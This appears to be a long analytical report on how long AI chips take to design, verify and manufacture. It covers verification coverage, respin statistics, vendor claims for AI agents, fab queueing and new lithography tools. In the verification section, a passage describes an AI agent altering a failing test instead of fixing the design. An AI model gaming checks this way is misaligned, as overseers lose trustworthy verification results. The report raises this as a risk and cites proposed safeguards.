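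Engineers use coverage to decide when they have tested enough. Line coverage is the share of the RTL's lines that the tests have executed. It can reach 100% for the faulty queue, because the mistake is a missing line. Functional coverage tracks which situations on the engineers' list have been tested, and it would reveal the gap only if the list included "reset in the middle of traffic". According to Wong and colleagues, about 90% of test cases go quickly, but the rest can take weeks of writing targeted tests.

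In formal verification, the engineer states a property, such as "every item accepted since the last reset comes out once, in order", and a tool tries to prove it mathematically or find a sequence of inputs that violates it. The shortest sequence that exposes the queue's fault takes five clock cycles: write, read, reset, write, read. A bounded check covers only a fixed number of cycles, so one that stopped at four would miss the fault. An unbounded proof covers any number of cycles, but it depends on the engineer's assumptions. If the engineer assumes that resets happen only at power-up, the tool will prove the faulty queue correct. Formal tools also run out of capacity on wide data paths, so engineers use them on selected blocks and simulate the whole chip.

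Emulation on reprogrammable chips allows much longer tests. At 50 MHz, a trillion clock cycles take under six hours, compared with about 230 days in simulation. Siemens (2026) reports that its system captured trillions of cycles in days for Nvidia, before any silicon existed. This is enough to run real AI workloads. Such a run would expose the faulty queue only if the software happened to reset it at a bad moment, and engineers would still have to trace the corrupted data back to its source. A manufactured chip at 2 GHz runs a trillion cycles in about eight minutes, so bring-up soon goes beyond what was tested in emulation.

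The remaining checks are equivalence checking and physical sign-off. Equivalence checking proves that the logic gates do the same thing as the RTL, and engineers repeat it whenever a tool changes the gates. Physical sign-off checks that the layout follows the foundry's rules, the wiring matches the circuit, every part gets enough power, and signals arrive on time across a range of temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variations. The faulty queue could pass both checks, because its bug is in the RTL as well as the gates and neither check tests whether the RTL itself is correct.

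A chip can fail as a system even if none of its blocks has such a bug. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points to interactions between firmware, workloads, power and security that different teams check separately, or that nobody writes down until they show up during bring-up.

### Why designs pile up at the checks

A full set of simulation tests for a complex chip can use thousands of processor core-hours. If one run takes 4,000 core-hours, a company with 1,000 cores can finish six runs a day. An AI that produces 20 versions of the design a day would add 14 to the backlog daily, and making it faster would only lengthen the queue. Wang expresses this as a condition:

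(versions per day × share sent for full checking × checking time per version) ÷ number of checkers < 1

A quick first test that passes one version in four would send five a day for full checking, which the company could handle, but it may also reject good designs. Human reviewers can also become a bottleneck if they receive more versions than they can check.

Changes to a design also make earlier test results out of date. Wang extends the earlier made-up example, in which writing takes 20 of every 100 units of time, coordination and review take 10, and checking takes 70. An AI that writes 20 times faster cuts the total to 81. If the team can also reuse three-quarters of the old checking, and spends 4 units tracking what is still valid, the total falls to 32.5. By the same arithmetic, reuse without faster writing gives a total of 51.5, so in this example reuse alone saves 48.5 units, compared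 with 19 for faster writing alone.

How many verification results a team can safely reuse after a design change depends on what the change affects. Editing one line can disturb timing throughout the chip if it affects a signal that runs across it. A long rewrite of an arithmetic unit, however, may be provably equivalent to the old version. If the team can't tell which results still hold, it has to run every check again.

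Another problem is that an AI that writes both the design and its tests can make the same mistake in both. If it assumes that resets happen only at power-up, it may write the faulty queue, a reference model that never expects a reset in mid-traffic, and tests that never try one. The queue would then match the model and pass every test despite the fault. Having three more AI models review the work adds little if they read the specification the same way. Worse, an agent that can edit its tests may change a failing test instead of correcting the design. Wang proposes keeping the official tests and constraints read-only for the agent, withholding some tests from it, and having somebody else approve any change to the requirements.

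These precautions require people who know what the chip is supposed to do. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys attributes 70% of respins to design errors arising from specification changes, which he says means that somebody misunderstood the specification. Writing the RTL faster does not make the specification clearer.

### How often the first chip fails

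The best-known figures on respins come from a survey that Siemens EDA runs with the Wilson Research Group. The survey's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found that only 14% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. Semiconductor Engineering reports that 75% of projects were behind schedule. In the 2022 edition, 24% of projects achieved first-silicon success and 66% were late. Historically, the success rate had been around 30%.

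Siemens commissioned the survey, wrote the questions and analysed the answers, and Wilson carried it out. Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits if customers think verification is getting harder. It says it left its own customer list out of the 2024 sample to avoid bias.

A newer edition, Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports first-silicon success of 5%, down from 14.4% two years earlier. The executive findings, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), add that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are late. Of the 604 participants, 320 worked on the kind of chip counted in the 5% figure, and the rest worked on FPGAs. The 5% therefore represents only about 16 projects, but chance alone would very rarely produce a drop from 14% to 5% in a sample of this size.

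The long-term trend is less reliable. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says the survey recruited people from industry lists until 2022 and used a sample provider from 2024. The 2024 report conflicts with this, saying its sample also came from industry lists. If recruitment did change, some of the fall from 24% to 14% may be due to differences in who answered. The 2024 and 2026 editions are easier to compare with each other, but some questions in 2024 had many missing answers, and the 2026 edition had more respondents working on processors and AI chips, which may be harder to get right.

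The shift towards such projects makes the new figure more relevant to AI hardware. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that first-silicon success has fallen especially sharply among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies. Harry Foster, who leads the study, says no single cause is clear from the data. Workload may be contributing. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match.

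Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, Schirrmeister said, so a 5% success rate doesn't mean that 95% of projects were unexpectedly delayed.

### What a respin costs in time

The average effect of respins on the schedule is:

expected time = first-pass time + the sum, over possible respins, of (probability of the respin × delay it causes)

The delay depends on what has to change. A minor stepping, such as A0 to A1, usually changes a few masks for the metal wiring and needs only limited rechecking. A major one, such as A0 to B0, goes back through design, verification and layout, and usually needs a complete new mask set. A fairly quick major respin would take about six months, assuming eight weeks to find the fault, fix it and check the fix, 12 weeks for masks and wafers, and six weeks for packaging and testing. It would take over eight months using the slower figures from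 earlier of two months for masks and three for wafers.

If the 30-month project has a 50% chance of one six-month respin, its expected time is 30 + 0.5 × 6 = 33 months. Cutting a month off design reduces this to 32 months. Halving the chance of a respin through better checking reduces it to 31.5 months, which saves half a month more.

With other assumptions, halving the chance of a respin saves this many months:

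| Original chance of a respin | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 9-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 86% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The bottom row uses the failure rate from the 2024 survey. Halving the chance of a respin saves more time on average than cutting a month from design if the original chance times the delay is more than two months. A team that already rarely needs respins, or that expects only minor steppings, would save more time by shortening design by a month.

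The table allows for only one respin. If every new version had a 50% chance of needing another, the project would average one respin, and the expected delay would be six months instead of three. Cutting that chance to 25% would then save four months. Real projects probably fall between these two cases, since later versions should have fewer faults.

By the same formula, an extra month of verification before tape-out shortens the expected schedule if it lowers the chance of a six-month respin by more than about 17 percentage points. In practice, a team can't measure that chance for its own chip, and it may care more about avoiding a bad outcome than about the average. Engineers can also work around some bugs in firmware, without a respin.

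### What vendors claim for verification agents

EDA tool vendors now offer AI agents that plan and run tests and look for the causes of failures. Cadence (2026) advertises up to ten times higher productivity for its ChipStack agent in writing designs and tests, planning, and debugging, but doesn't state a baseline. Only two of the four early-access companies quoted in the release give figures. Altera reports about ten times less verification effort "in some areas". Tenstorrent, which designs processors and AI chips, reports that formal verification took up to four times less time on three blocks during a three-month trial. Tenstorrent's figure is more useful because the company specifies what it tested. Both figures come from customers, but Cadence chose which quotes to publish.

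Cadence claims that a later version of the agent makes checking cycles at Nvidia more than 40 times faster, cutting a typical five-week loop to less than a day. The announcement describes what each engineer "will use", so it reads more like a plan than a measurement of past projects.

Synopsys (2026) claims up to 50 times faster "time-to-validated RTL" and 20% more coverage than "traditional verification workflows" without its own agents, which is a vague baseline. Customers were still evaluating the product when Synopsys announced it in July. A day later, in an announcement with AMD and Microsoft, Synopsys (2026) reported a much smaller initial gain. Debug closure, the work of finding and fixing the causes of failed tests, took up to 40% less time, which makes it up to about 1.7 times as fast.

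In Siemens's toolkit, agents draft test plans and trace faults, and engineers approve each step. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports that Siemens has since added "self-verifying" agents to another product. Whether self-verification helps depends on the source of the correct answers that the agents check against.

Wang warns against comparing or multiplying these speed-ups because the vendors measure different tasks against different baselines. None of the figures measures a reduction in the time it takes to deliver a chip.

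### Will AI help verification most?

There is a good case that AI will shorten chip design. Verification is the largest part of the work, and a computer can check many of its results. It can test whether a formal tool's counterexample breaks the design, and an equivalence checker can reject a bad rewrite without anyone reading it. Writing targeted tests for the last 10% of cases also suits an AI agent well, because the work is slow but has a measurable target.

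The potential saving is large even if the vendors exaggerate. If verification took nine of the 18 months before tape-out and nothing overlapped with it, making all of it four times faster would save almost seven months, and making it 50 times faster would save only about two more. Tenstorrent reported a fourfold speed-up at best, and only for part of the work. Verification also overlaps with RTL and layout, so the actual saving would be smaller.

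A machine can only check what somebody has specified, which weakens this argument. An agent could raise the faulty queue's line coverage to 100% and prove several true properties about it without testing the reset that breaks it. AI could also help by pointing out ambiguities in the specification and proposing tricky cases to test, but a person would still have to decide what the chip should do.

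AI is already common in verification. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that 82.8% of participants use it beyond pilot projects, mostly for debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage. They report better productivity and faster debugging, but the survey can't show how many respins there would have been without AI. First-silicon success fell to 5% in the same survey, which is weak evidence against AI because only 9.0% of participants have it broadly integrated across their verification work, the definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods, and the chips themselves have changed.

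AI will probably help most with changes to existing blocks, where the old version serves as the specification. A new AI chip has more open questions, particularly about how new hardware will work with unfinished firmware. Agents may still help there even if the tape-out date stays the same, because teams can use the time saved to run more checks. If those checks cut the chance of a six-month respin from 50% to 25%, working hardware would arrive a month and a half sooner on average.

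## From finished design to volume production in an existing factory

After tape-out, when the design team hands over the finished layout, the schedule depends mostly on factories. Negele concluded that going from tape-out to mass production on existing process nodes could probably be faster if chip companies spent more on it than is currently profitable. How much time the extra spending could save depends on how long each step takes.

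### From the layout to the first samples

The shapes in a chip layout are so small that light blurs them during printing, rounding off corners and shortening the ends of lines. In a step called optical proximity correction, engineers distort the pattern on the mask in the opposite direction so that the blurred result matches the layout. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026), a paper on making quantum chips, gives small additions to corners ("serifs") and adjusted "hammerheads" as examples. For every critical layer of the chip, software simulates how a mask would print, compares the result with the layout, shifts the edges and tries again.

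A machine then draws each pattern on a coated plate with an electron beam, and other machines etch, inspect and repair the plate. *ZettaLith* estimates two to three months from data preparation to finished masks. But the fab can start wafers when the masks for the lowest layers arrive, and it may not need those for the top wiring until weeks later. This overlap, together with priority handling, helps explain how some chips get from tape-out to first silicon in 8 to 12 weeks.

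In the fab, each layer goes through a similar loop. Machines deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, expose the resist through the mask, develop it, etch away what the resist doesn't protect, then clean and measure the wafer. They build the transistors first, then the wiring that connects them. The process can take up to 1,400 steps, according to a 2021 text by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which EMSNow republished.

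Chips that need more manufacturing steps take longer to make. When TSMC's 3nm node was running three to four months behind its predecessor's schedule, SemiAnalysis expected wafer shipments to slip by about six months, because each wafer would also spend longer in the fab.

Before packaging, a tester touches needles to the contacts of every die on the wafer to check which dies work. This wafer test matters more for AI chips than for most others, because a dead processor die that the test misses can spoil the expensive memory packaged with it. The packaging line then mounts the good dies and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, attaches the base to a larger board and sends the package to final test. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, allows four to eight weeks for final assembly and test.

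An AI system usually needs several new chips at once. In 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that six chips for the Rubin platform were in the fab and that volume production would follow the next year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*). The six included a graphics processor, a CPU and two network switches. A delay to any one of them could hold up complete racks.

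### From the first samples to volume

Three kinds of testing follow, and Wang warns against treating them as one. Bring-up and characterisation check whether the design works across the full range of voltages, temperatures and software. Production test checks each copy for manufacturing defects. Qualification checks whether the chips will last. A common life test runs samples hot for 1,000 hours, about six weeks.

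Customers also have to reserve production capacity in advance. According to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* (2026), TSMC asks customers how many wafers they will need each quarter, tells them how many they will get, and then has them pay to secure that allocation. They must now do so about six months before manufacturing begins, and fabrication and packaging take another four to six months, so customers have to commit 10 to 12 months before the chips arrive.

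The published times fit together as follows.

| Part of the process | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mask data and mask making, leading node | 2–3 months | *ZettaLith*, 2025, an estimate |
| Wafer processing | 12 weeks on average, 14–20 for advanced processes | Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 |
| Final assembly and test | 4–8 weeks | ECIA, undated |
| Wafers and packaging together, at TSMC | 4–6 months | Culpium, 2026 |

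The time from first samples to production is much less certain. Cognichip, a start-up that wants to automate chip design, put it at another 12 to 18 months in an interview with SemiWiki. Cognichip benefits if customers think chip development is slow, and some companies plan for much less time. OpenAI presented working samples of its Jalapeño chip in June 2026 and aimed for gigawatt-scale production about six months later, by the end of the year. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that validation, the yield ramp, system integration and software had to fit into that period.

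A new chip is easier to ramp on an existing process node. Ning and colleagues note that yields rise the longer a node has been in production, so the chip benefits from what the foundry learned on other customers' wafers. For the large die in the earlier yield example, cutting defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre raises the yield from 28% to 49%, which gives 77% more working chips from the same number of wafers.

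### Why wafers spend so long waiting

Much of a wafer's time in the fab is spent in queues. Queueing theory has a standard approximation for how much:

cycle time ÷ processing time = 1 + V × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the fraction of time the machines are busy, and V measures how irregular the flow is. V is zero if batches arrive at even intervals and all take equally long to process. It rises when arrivals bunch up, some jobs take much longer than others, or machines break down.

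With V at 0.3, the ratio is 1.7 if the machines are busy 70% of the time, 3.7 at 90% and 6.7 at 95%. It rises steeply because of the term u ÷ (1 − u). A machine can work off a backlog only in time it would otherwise spend idle, and going from 70% to 90% busy cuts that time from 30% to 10% of the total.

Wafers spend 20 weeks in the fab from the earlier examples. If its machines are busy 90% of the time and V is 0.3, processing takes only 5.4 of those weeks and waiting takes 14.6. At 70%, the same wafers would be finished in 9.2 weeks. The machines work at the same speed in both cases, but at 70% they are idle more often, so one is more likely to be free when a batch arrives.

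Lowering machine utilization from 90% to 70% also cuts output by 22%, from 5,000 wafers a week to about 3,900. Including six weeks of packaging, an order of 60,000 wafers would take 31 weeks instead of 38, but one of 600,000 would take about 170 weeks instead of 146. For orders above roughly 190,000 wafers, the slower output adds more time than the shorter queues save.

A customer in a hurry could instead pay the foundry to keep spare capacity. The fab would then make about 1,100 fewer wafers a week, worth about $1.2 billion a year at an assumed price of $20,000 a wafer. Alternatively, the fab could install 29% more machines and keep its output at 5,000 wafers a week. Both options fit Negele's conclusion, since they save time at a cost few customers would accept today.

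These numbers depend on an assumption that nobody outside the foundries can check. The formula describes a single machine, but fabs have groups of identical machines, and a batch can take whichever becomes free. By the usual extension of the formula, a group of four machines at 90% use has a ratio of only 1.6 if V is 0.3. However, V could be much higher in real fabs, because wafers return to the same machines many times, so one breakdown disrupts many steps, and because some machines wait until they can process several batches together. The ratio of 3.7 is therefore an illustration, not a measurement of any fab.

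Fab managers use the same ratio. *The power of digital*, an article by the consulting firm McKinsey, recommends plotting how busy a fab is against its cycle time divided by the theoretical minimum. In its hypothetical example, a fab takes on a wider mix of products, and the managers respond to the disruption by starting more wafers. The extra wafers clog the line, so cycle time rises sharply and the machines end up less busy than before. Starting fewer wafers would fix this.

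Some real fabs have had this problem. McKinsey reports that some cut the number of wafers in progress by 25% over 12 months while monthly shipments stayed the same. Since the number in progress equals average cycle time multiplied by output, cycle time must also have fallen by about 25%. In a fab with a 20-week cycle time, that would shorten every customer's wait by five weeks. McKinsey sells this kind of advice and doesn't name the fabs. A fab that already limits how many wafers it starts would have less to gain.

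### Priority batches

A customer can pay for a hot lot, a priority batch that skips the queue at each machine. It waits only for the job already in progress and for other priority batches.

Suppose priority batches, known as hot lots, take up 5% of the machines' time in the 20-week fab. By an approximation from queueing theory, they finish in about 7 weeks instead of 20, and ordinary batches are delayed by less than a week.

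The advantage of priority shrinks if many customers buy it. If half of all batches had priority, they would take 8 weeks and the others 32. If all batches had it, they would all take 20 weeks again. Priority reorders a fab's work without increasing its output, so it suits samples and respins but can't speed up a whole production run at a busy fab.

A saving of 13 weeks is probably a high estimate. Wong and colleagues say only that hot lots finish several weeks early. If waiting took up half of the 20 weeks instead of nearly three-quarters, a hot lot would still need about 11 weeks, saving about nine.

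### Paying to overlap the steps

The remaining savings come from starting work before the results of the previous step are known. Suppose masks take eight weeks, ordinary wafers 20, packaging and test six, bring-up eight and life tests six. A very cautious company does everything in sequence. It gets samples in week 34, finishes bring-up in week 42 and life tests in week 48, and only then orders production wafers. The first production chips are ready in week 74.

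Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Change | First production chips |
|---|---|
| Everything in sequence | week 74 |
| Sample wafers get priority and take 7 weeks | week 61 |
| Life tests run during bring-up | week 55 |
| Production wafers start when the samples arrive | week 47 |
| Production wafers start together with the sample wafers | week 34 |

The total falls by more than half without faster machines. Real projects already do some of this. In the 30-month example, the 12 months after tape-out are too short for a second ordinary trip through the fab, so the schedule works only if production wafers start before bring-up ends.

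Running life tests during bring-up requires little besides extra samples and test equipment. Different tests can also run at the same time on separate samples, so the longest one sets the schedule. The results may lose their value if bring-up leads to a new version of the chip, because the company then has to show that the change doesn't affect them.

Starting production wafers early is far more expensive, because the company may have to throw them away. In the last row of the table, production starts 21 weeks before the end of bring-up. At 5,000 wafers a week, that puts 105,000 wafers at risk, worth $2.1 billion at the assumed price. Every week by which production moves forward adds another $100 million of wafers to the gamble, and the week is only gained if the chip turns out to be good. If p is the chance that it isn't, then:

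expected loss per week gained = weekly wafer bill × p ÷ (1 − p)

Each week gained costs $100 million on average if the chance of failure is 50%, and $25 million if it is 20%. Better verification before tape-out therefore both avoids respins and makes it cheaper to start production early.

For comparison, Culpium's analysis puts Nvidia's 2025 purchases from TSMC at $23.3 billion, or about $450 million a week. A buyer of that size could afford to gain some weeks this way, especially on a design close to its last one, but a start-up with its first chip could not. The formula somewhat overstates the loss, because serious faults often show up early in bring-up, when the company can stop starting new wafers, and a half-finished wafer has cost less than a finished one.

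The company can reduce the loss further by holding some wafers part-finished. Designers scatter spare logic gates around a chip without connecting them to anything. If bring-up reveals a small fault, they may be able to fix it by changing only the wiring to use some of these gates. The fab then needs new masks for a few wiring layers, and it can use them on the held wafers, which already have their transistors.

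If the transistors take half of the 20 weeks, a corrected chip made from held wafers is ready ten weeks sooner than one made from new wafers. If the correction gets priority, production from new wafers takes about seven weeks, and using held wafers saves only three or four. The savings from priority and from holding wafers therefore can't be added together. Held wafers don't help if the fault requires changes to the transistors.

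Holding a few batches of production wafers as insurance and letting the rest run makes more sense than holding them all. If all were held in the fastest schedule, they would reach their first wiring layer in week 18 and wait until bring-up ended in week 29, delaying even a faultless chip from week 34 to week 45.

The booking deadline limits all of this. In the fastest schedule, production wafers start eight weeks after tape-out, so the customer has to commit to a quantity about 18 weeks before the design is finished. A company that waits for working samples before booking production capacity will wait another six months for it, however quickly it completes bring-up.

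Saving these 40 weeks matters less to a customer with a very large order. At 5,000 wafers a week, the last chips of a 60,000-wafer order would be ready in week 46 instead of week 86, which cuts the wait by almost half. The last chips of a 600,000-wafer order would be ready in week 154 instead of week 194, which cuts the wait by about a fifth.

### Faster mask computation

The largest speed-up claimed for any step after tape-out is in computing mask patterns. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves this work from ordinary processors to graphics processors, which suit it because the same optical calculation has to be repeated for many small areas. Wang cites a joint claim by Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys that certain mask calculations run 40 to 60 times faster. Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating The GPU Revolution* attributes the wider adoption of graphics processors in mask making to potential savings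 in cost and time, despite some challenges.

If the calculation takes two weeks in total, a 40-fold speedup cuts it to about eight hours and a 60-fold speedup to less than six. Either saves just under two weeks, which is 1.5% of the 30-month project and 6% of the 34-week schedule from tape-out to the first production chips. These shares would roughly double if the calculation took four weeks. The speedup doesn't shorten the time needed to draw every mask with an electron beam or to process the wafers in the fab.

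The saving may be less than two weeks, because the foundry can calculate the masks for the upper layers while the fab works on the lower ones. Only the first few masks delay the wafers. A respin would save a similar amount of time again, or less if only the wiring changed.

With 40 times as much computing power per mask, foundries may also use the extra speed to run more elaborate corrections that make the printed patterns more accurate, just as design teams with faster tools may improve a chip instead of finishing it early. If this raises the yield, a customer with a large order might gain more from the higher yield than from the two weeks saved.

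### AI in the fab and in production test

The claimed gains from AI inside fabs are much smaller. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* gives the same 3–5% gain in equipment throughput that Wang cites. By the queueing formula, a gain of that size could mean a chip is finished sooner, depending on how the fab uses the extra throughput.

If every machine in the 20-week fab could handle 4% more wafers and the fab started the same number as before, the machines would be busy 86.5% of the time instead of 90%. The ratio of cycle time to processing time would drop from 3.7 to 2.9, and wafers would take about 16 weeks. If the fab started 4% more wafers instead, cycle time would stay at 20 weeks. Foundries earn money per wafer, so when demand exceeds capacity they will usually start more wafers. This would help large orders slightly, completing an order of 600,000 wafers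 four to five weeks sooner.

AI could also speed up repairs. After a breakdown, technicians must find the cause, check for damage and decide whether the machine can return to production. McKinsey estimates that automating these checks can cut downtime by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure, which implies that the average failure now stops a machine for about 50 hours. Shorter stoppages improve both parts of the formula, because machines are available for more time and the flow becomes more regular. However, McKinsey describes potential gains and doesn't report how cycle times changed at any particular fab.

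Reviewing a change to the manufacturing process and running the trial batches takes nine to 12 months. McKinsey thinks generative AI could cut approval times by up to 20%, or roughly two months. A chip that uses a settled process wouldn't have to wait for such a review, so the saving matters more if the production ramp stalls and the foundry has to change the process to raise the yield.

Better inspection could speed up the ramp by finding defects sooner. If a fault in an early layer goes unnoticed until wafer test, the fab may have started three or four months' worth of wafers with the same fault. McKinsey expects AI monitoring to remove the need for wafers made only to check quality, which would free capacity for products, but gives no figure for faster yield improvement. Shorter cycle times also help because engineers can test more corrections each year. If wafers take 20 weeks, engineers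 can try a correction and see the result two or three times a year, compared with about seven times using priority batches that take seven weeks.

Wang describes a study of production testing at the chipmaker NXP, whose chips went through 41 to 164 tests each. The study proposed dropping 42–74% of the tests for some devices. Testing time wouldn't necessarily fall by the same percentage, because some tests take much longer than others. For example, if ten slow tests out of 100 take up 80% of the time, dropping 60 of the quick ones saves only about 13%.

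Faster testing also does little to bring forward the delivery date unless the testers are the bottleneck. Cutting a ten-minute test to five minutes delivers each chip only five minutes earlier if the testers can keep up with the packaging line, but it doubles the number of chips that leave the factory each week if they can't.

Dropping tests can also slow the ramp. A test that almost every chip passes may still catch a drift in the manufacturing process or a rare defect, and engineers use the failures to work out what is going wrong in the fab. A company that drops such a test to ship its first chips sooner may take longer to raise the yield.

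## New manufacturing tools proposed to make chips faster

Customers can already shorten the wait by paying for priority, spare capacity and early starts on existing machines. Some companies want to replace the machines instead. Most of their proposals concern lithography, the step that prints each layer's pattern on the wafer. Others would reorganise the whole factory, and the most radical would build products atom by atom.

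### Writing patterns without masks

An electron-beam writer draws the pattern directly into the resist, so it needs no mask. Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating Innovation With An E-Beam Lithography System* explains that writing can begin as soon as a technician loads the layout file, and that one wafer can carry several versions of a design. Skipping the mask would remove a wait of up to two or three months for a leading node.

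The drawback is the time each wafer takes:

exposure time = dose × area ÷ beam current

The dose is the electric charge that the resist needs per unit of area. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, so at a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a fully exposed layer needs about 71,000 microcoulombs. A one-microampere beam delivers one microcoulomb a second, so it takes about 20 hours to expose the layer. If the pattern covers only a quarter of the surface, exposure takes about five hours, plus the time for moving and aligning the wafer.

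Fabs print the finest layers of leading chips with 13.5-nanometre extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A current EUV scanner processes 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026). An electron-beam writer would need a current of more than 4,000 microamperes to expose a full layer that fast.

Lowering the electron dose speeds up writing but makes the pattern less accurate, because electrons arrive at random. At 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a square 10 nanometres wide receives about 620 electrons, give or take 4%. At a tenth of that dose it receives about 62, give or take 13%, which makes edges ragged and can leave out small features. Raising the current also speeds up writing, but the electrons repel each other and blur the beam. Splitting the beam into thousands of smaller ones makes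 complicated patterns easier to draw, but if they all pass through the same lenses, their total current still causes blur.

Slow writing is acceptable for masks because one mask can print thousands of wafers. IMS Nanofabrication's *Our products* lists a mask writer with 262,144 beams that share at most one microampere and finish a mask in under ten hours. In *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026), the company describes a machine with 590,000 beams and claims that it writes masks for 2nm chips over ten times faster than the previous technology. Leading mask shops have used multi-beam writers for years, so today's mask-making times already include much of this gain. At ten hours each, a set of 80 masks would take one writer 33 days, or three writers 11 days.

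The Dutch company Mapper tried hardest to write whole wafers this way. Its first product had 65,000 beams and processed one wafer an hour, with patterns fine enough for the old 28nm node, according to *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (2019). An article on the technology site Habr says Mapper went bankrupt in December 2018, after almost 20 years without a production-grade machine. ASML, the only commercial maker of EUV scanners, bought its remaining assets. Van Gerven writes that ASML had concluded around 2000 that electron beams would never be fast enough.

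*Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* (LaPedus) gives the price of a standard EUV scanner as $180 million. A machine that processes one wafer an hour would have to cost about $800,000 to match the scanner's capacity per dollar.

The American company Multibeam avoids some of the blur by placing about 18 miniature columns side by side, each with its own beam and lenses.

| Machine | Speed | Finest patterns |
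|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | 220 wafers an hour | 13 nm |
| Mapper's FLX-1200 | 1 wafer an hour | 28nm node |
| Multibeam's MBX | 10 times a single-beam writer | about 30 nm |

MacWilliams, Multibeam's president, claimed 100 times the speed of single-beam systems in a conference abstract, without naming the system used for comparison, so the figure gives little indication of wafers per hour. On its product page, *MBX-300*, Multibeam promises "production-relevant throughput" but gives no number. LaPedus reports that the MBX is mainly for advanced packaging, photonics and quantum devices, not for leading processors. In July 2026 Multibeam (2026) announced an order from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, which will use the machine for research.

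Direct writing makes most sense for prototypes, because engineers may need only a few dies. At one microampere, writing one die of 8 square centimetres takes 13 minutes per layer, so ten dies with 80 layers take about a week. Writing a whole wafer with 80 layers would take 65 days, about as long as making the masks.

In the fastest schedule worked out earlier, direct writing would let sample wafers start eight weeks sooner, so bring-up would end in week 21 instead of week 29. The first production chips would still arrive in week 34, because production needs masks. The company would have 13 weeks' worth of unproven wafers in the fab instead of 21, so it would risk $1.3 billion instead of $2.1 billion. A company that waits for bring-up to end before starting production would get its first chips eight weeks sooner.

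For now this is hypothetical for AI chips, since no machine on sale writes the finest layers of a leading node at a useful speed. A fab could write only the coarser layers and use masks for the rest, but it would still have to wait for those masks. Prototypes made by direct writing also can't reveal faults in the production masks. The savings are more realistic for simpler devices. MacWilliams says that maskless writing can cut the cost of a prototype run of MEMS, tiny mechanical devices on silicon, to as little as 5% of what it would otherwise be.

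### Stamping patterns with nanoimprint

Nanoimprint lithography works like a stamp. In Canon's process, a nozzle deposits droplets of liquid resist on one part of the wafer, and the machine lowers a patterned mask into the resist. The resist fills the pattern by capillary action, ultraviolet light hardens it, and the machine lifts the mask and moves to the next part.

The machine needs neither a powerful light source nor large lenses, so it could be much cheaper than an EUV scanner. Asia Times' *Canon on cusp of nanoimprint chip-making revolution* (2022) gives theoretical savings of 90% in power and 40% in processing cost. Cheaper machines would help a fab add capacity, but the fab would still have to wait for the stamp to be made, as it does now for masks.

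Canon delivered a machine to Toshiba's memory business, now Kioxia, in 2017 and hoped for mass production by 2019. In 2022 Asia Times wrote that mass production had still not begun and that Kioxia was reportedly aiming for 2025. *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners* (Shilov, 2023) gives the tool's minimum line width as 14 nanometres, which is enough in principle for a 5nm-class chip.

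Defects and alignment were bigger obstacles than resolution. The stamp touches the wafer, so it can pick up particles and leave a defect each time it is pressed down. By the yield formula given earlier, ten times as many defects would cut the yield of a large AI processor die from 49% to 2%. Memory chips tolerate defects better because they have spare rows of cells. Each layer must also line up with the one below to within a few nanometres, and LaPedus calls this alignment nanoimprint's main weakness.

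In 2026 nanoimprint remained a niche technology. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, reports the start-up's claim of mass production, along with doubts about volumes, yields and whether the method works for other kinds of chip. Canon has also adapted nanoimprint to flatten wafers and planned to present the technique at a trade fair in December, according to HeadTopics' *キヤノン、ウエハー平坦化技術やArFドライ露光装置を紹介へ…SEMICON Japan 2026* (2026).

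### Brighter light and shorter wavelengths

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin, 50,000 times a second. ASML has shown a light source that doubles the number of droplets and raises the power from 600 to 1,000 watts. Evertiq reports that ASML expects this to increase output from 220 to about 330 wafers an hour by 2030.

Each exposure would take 5.5 seconds less, which would save a batch of 25 wafers with 20 EUV layers 45 minutes out of 20 weeks. The added capacity could save far more time. If the whole fab produced 50% more wafers, an order of 600,000 would spend 80 weeks in production instead of 120, but every other group of machines would have to keep up with the scanners.

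The start-up xLight wants to replace the tin droplets with a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them between rows of alternating magnets, which make them swing from side to side and emit light. 陳 writes in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕* that one laser could in theory supply up to 20 scanners, and that xLight promises 50% higher productivity in existing American fabs and twice the productivity in new ones.

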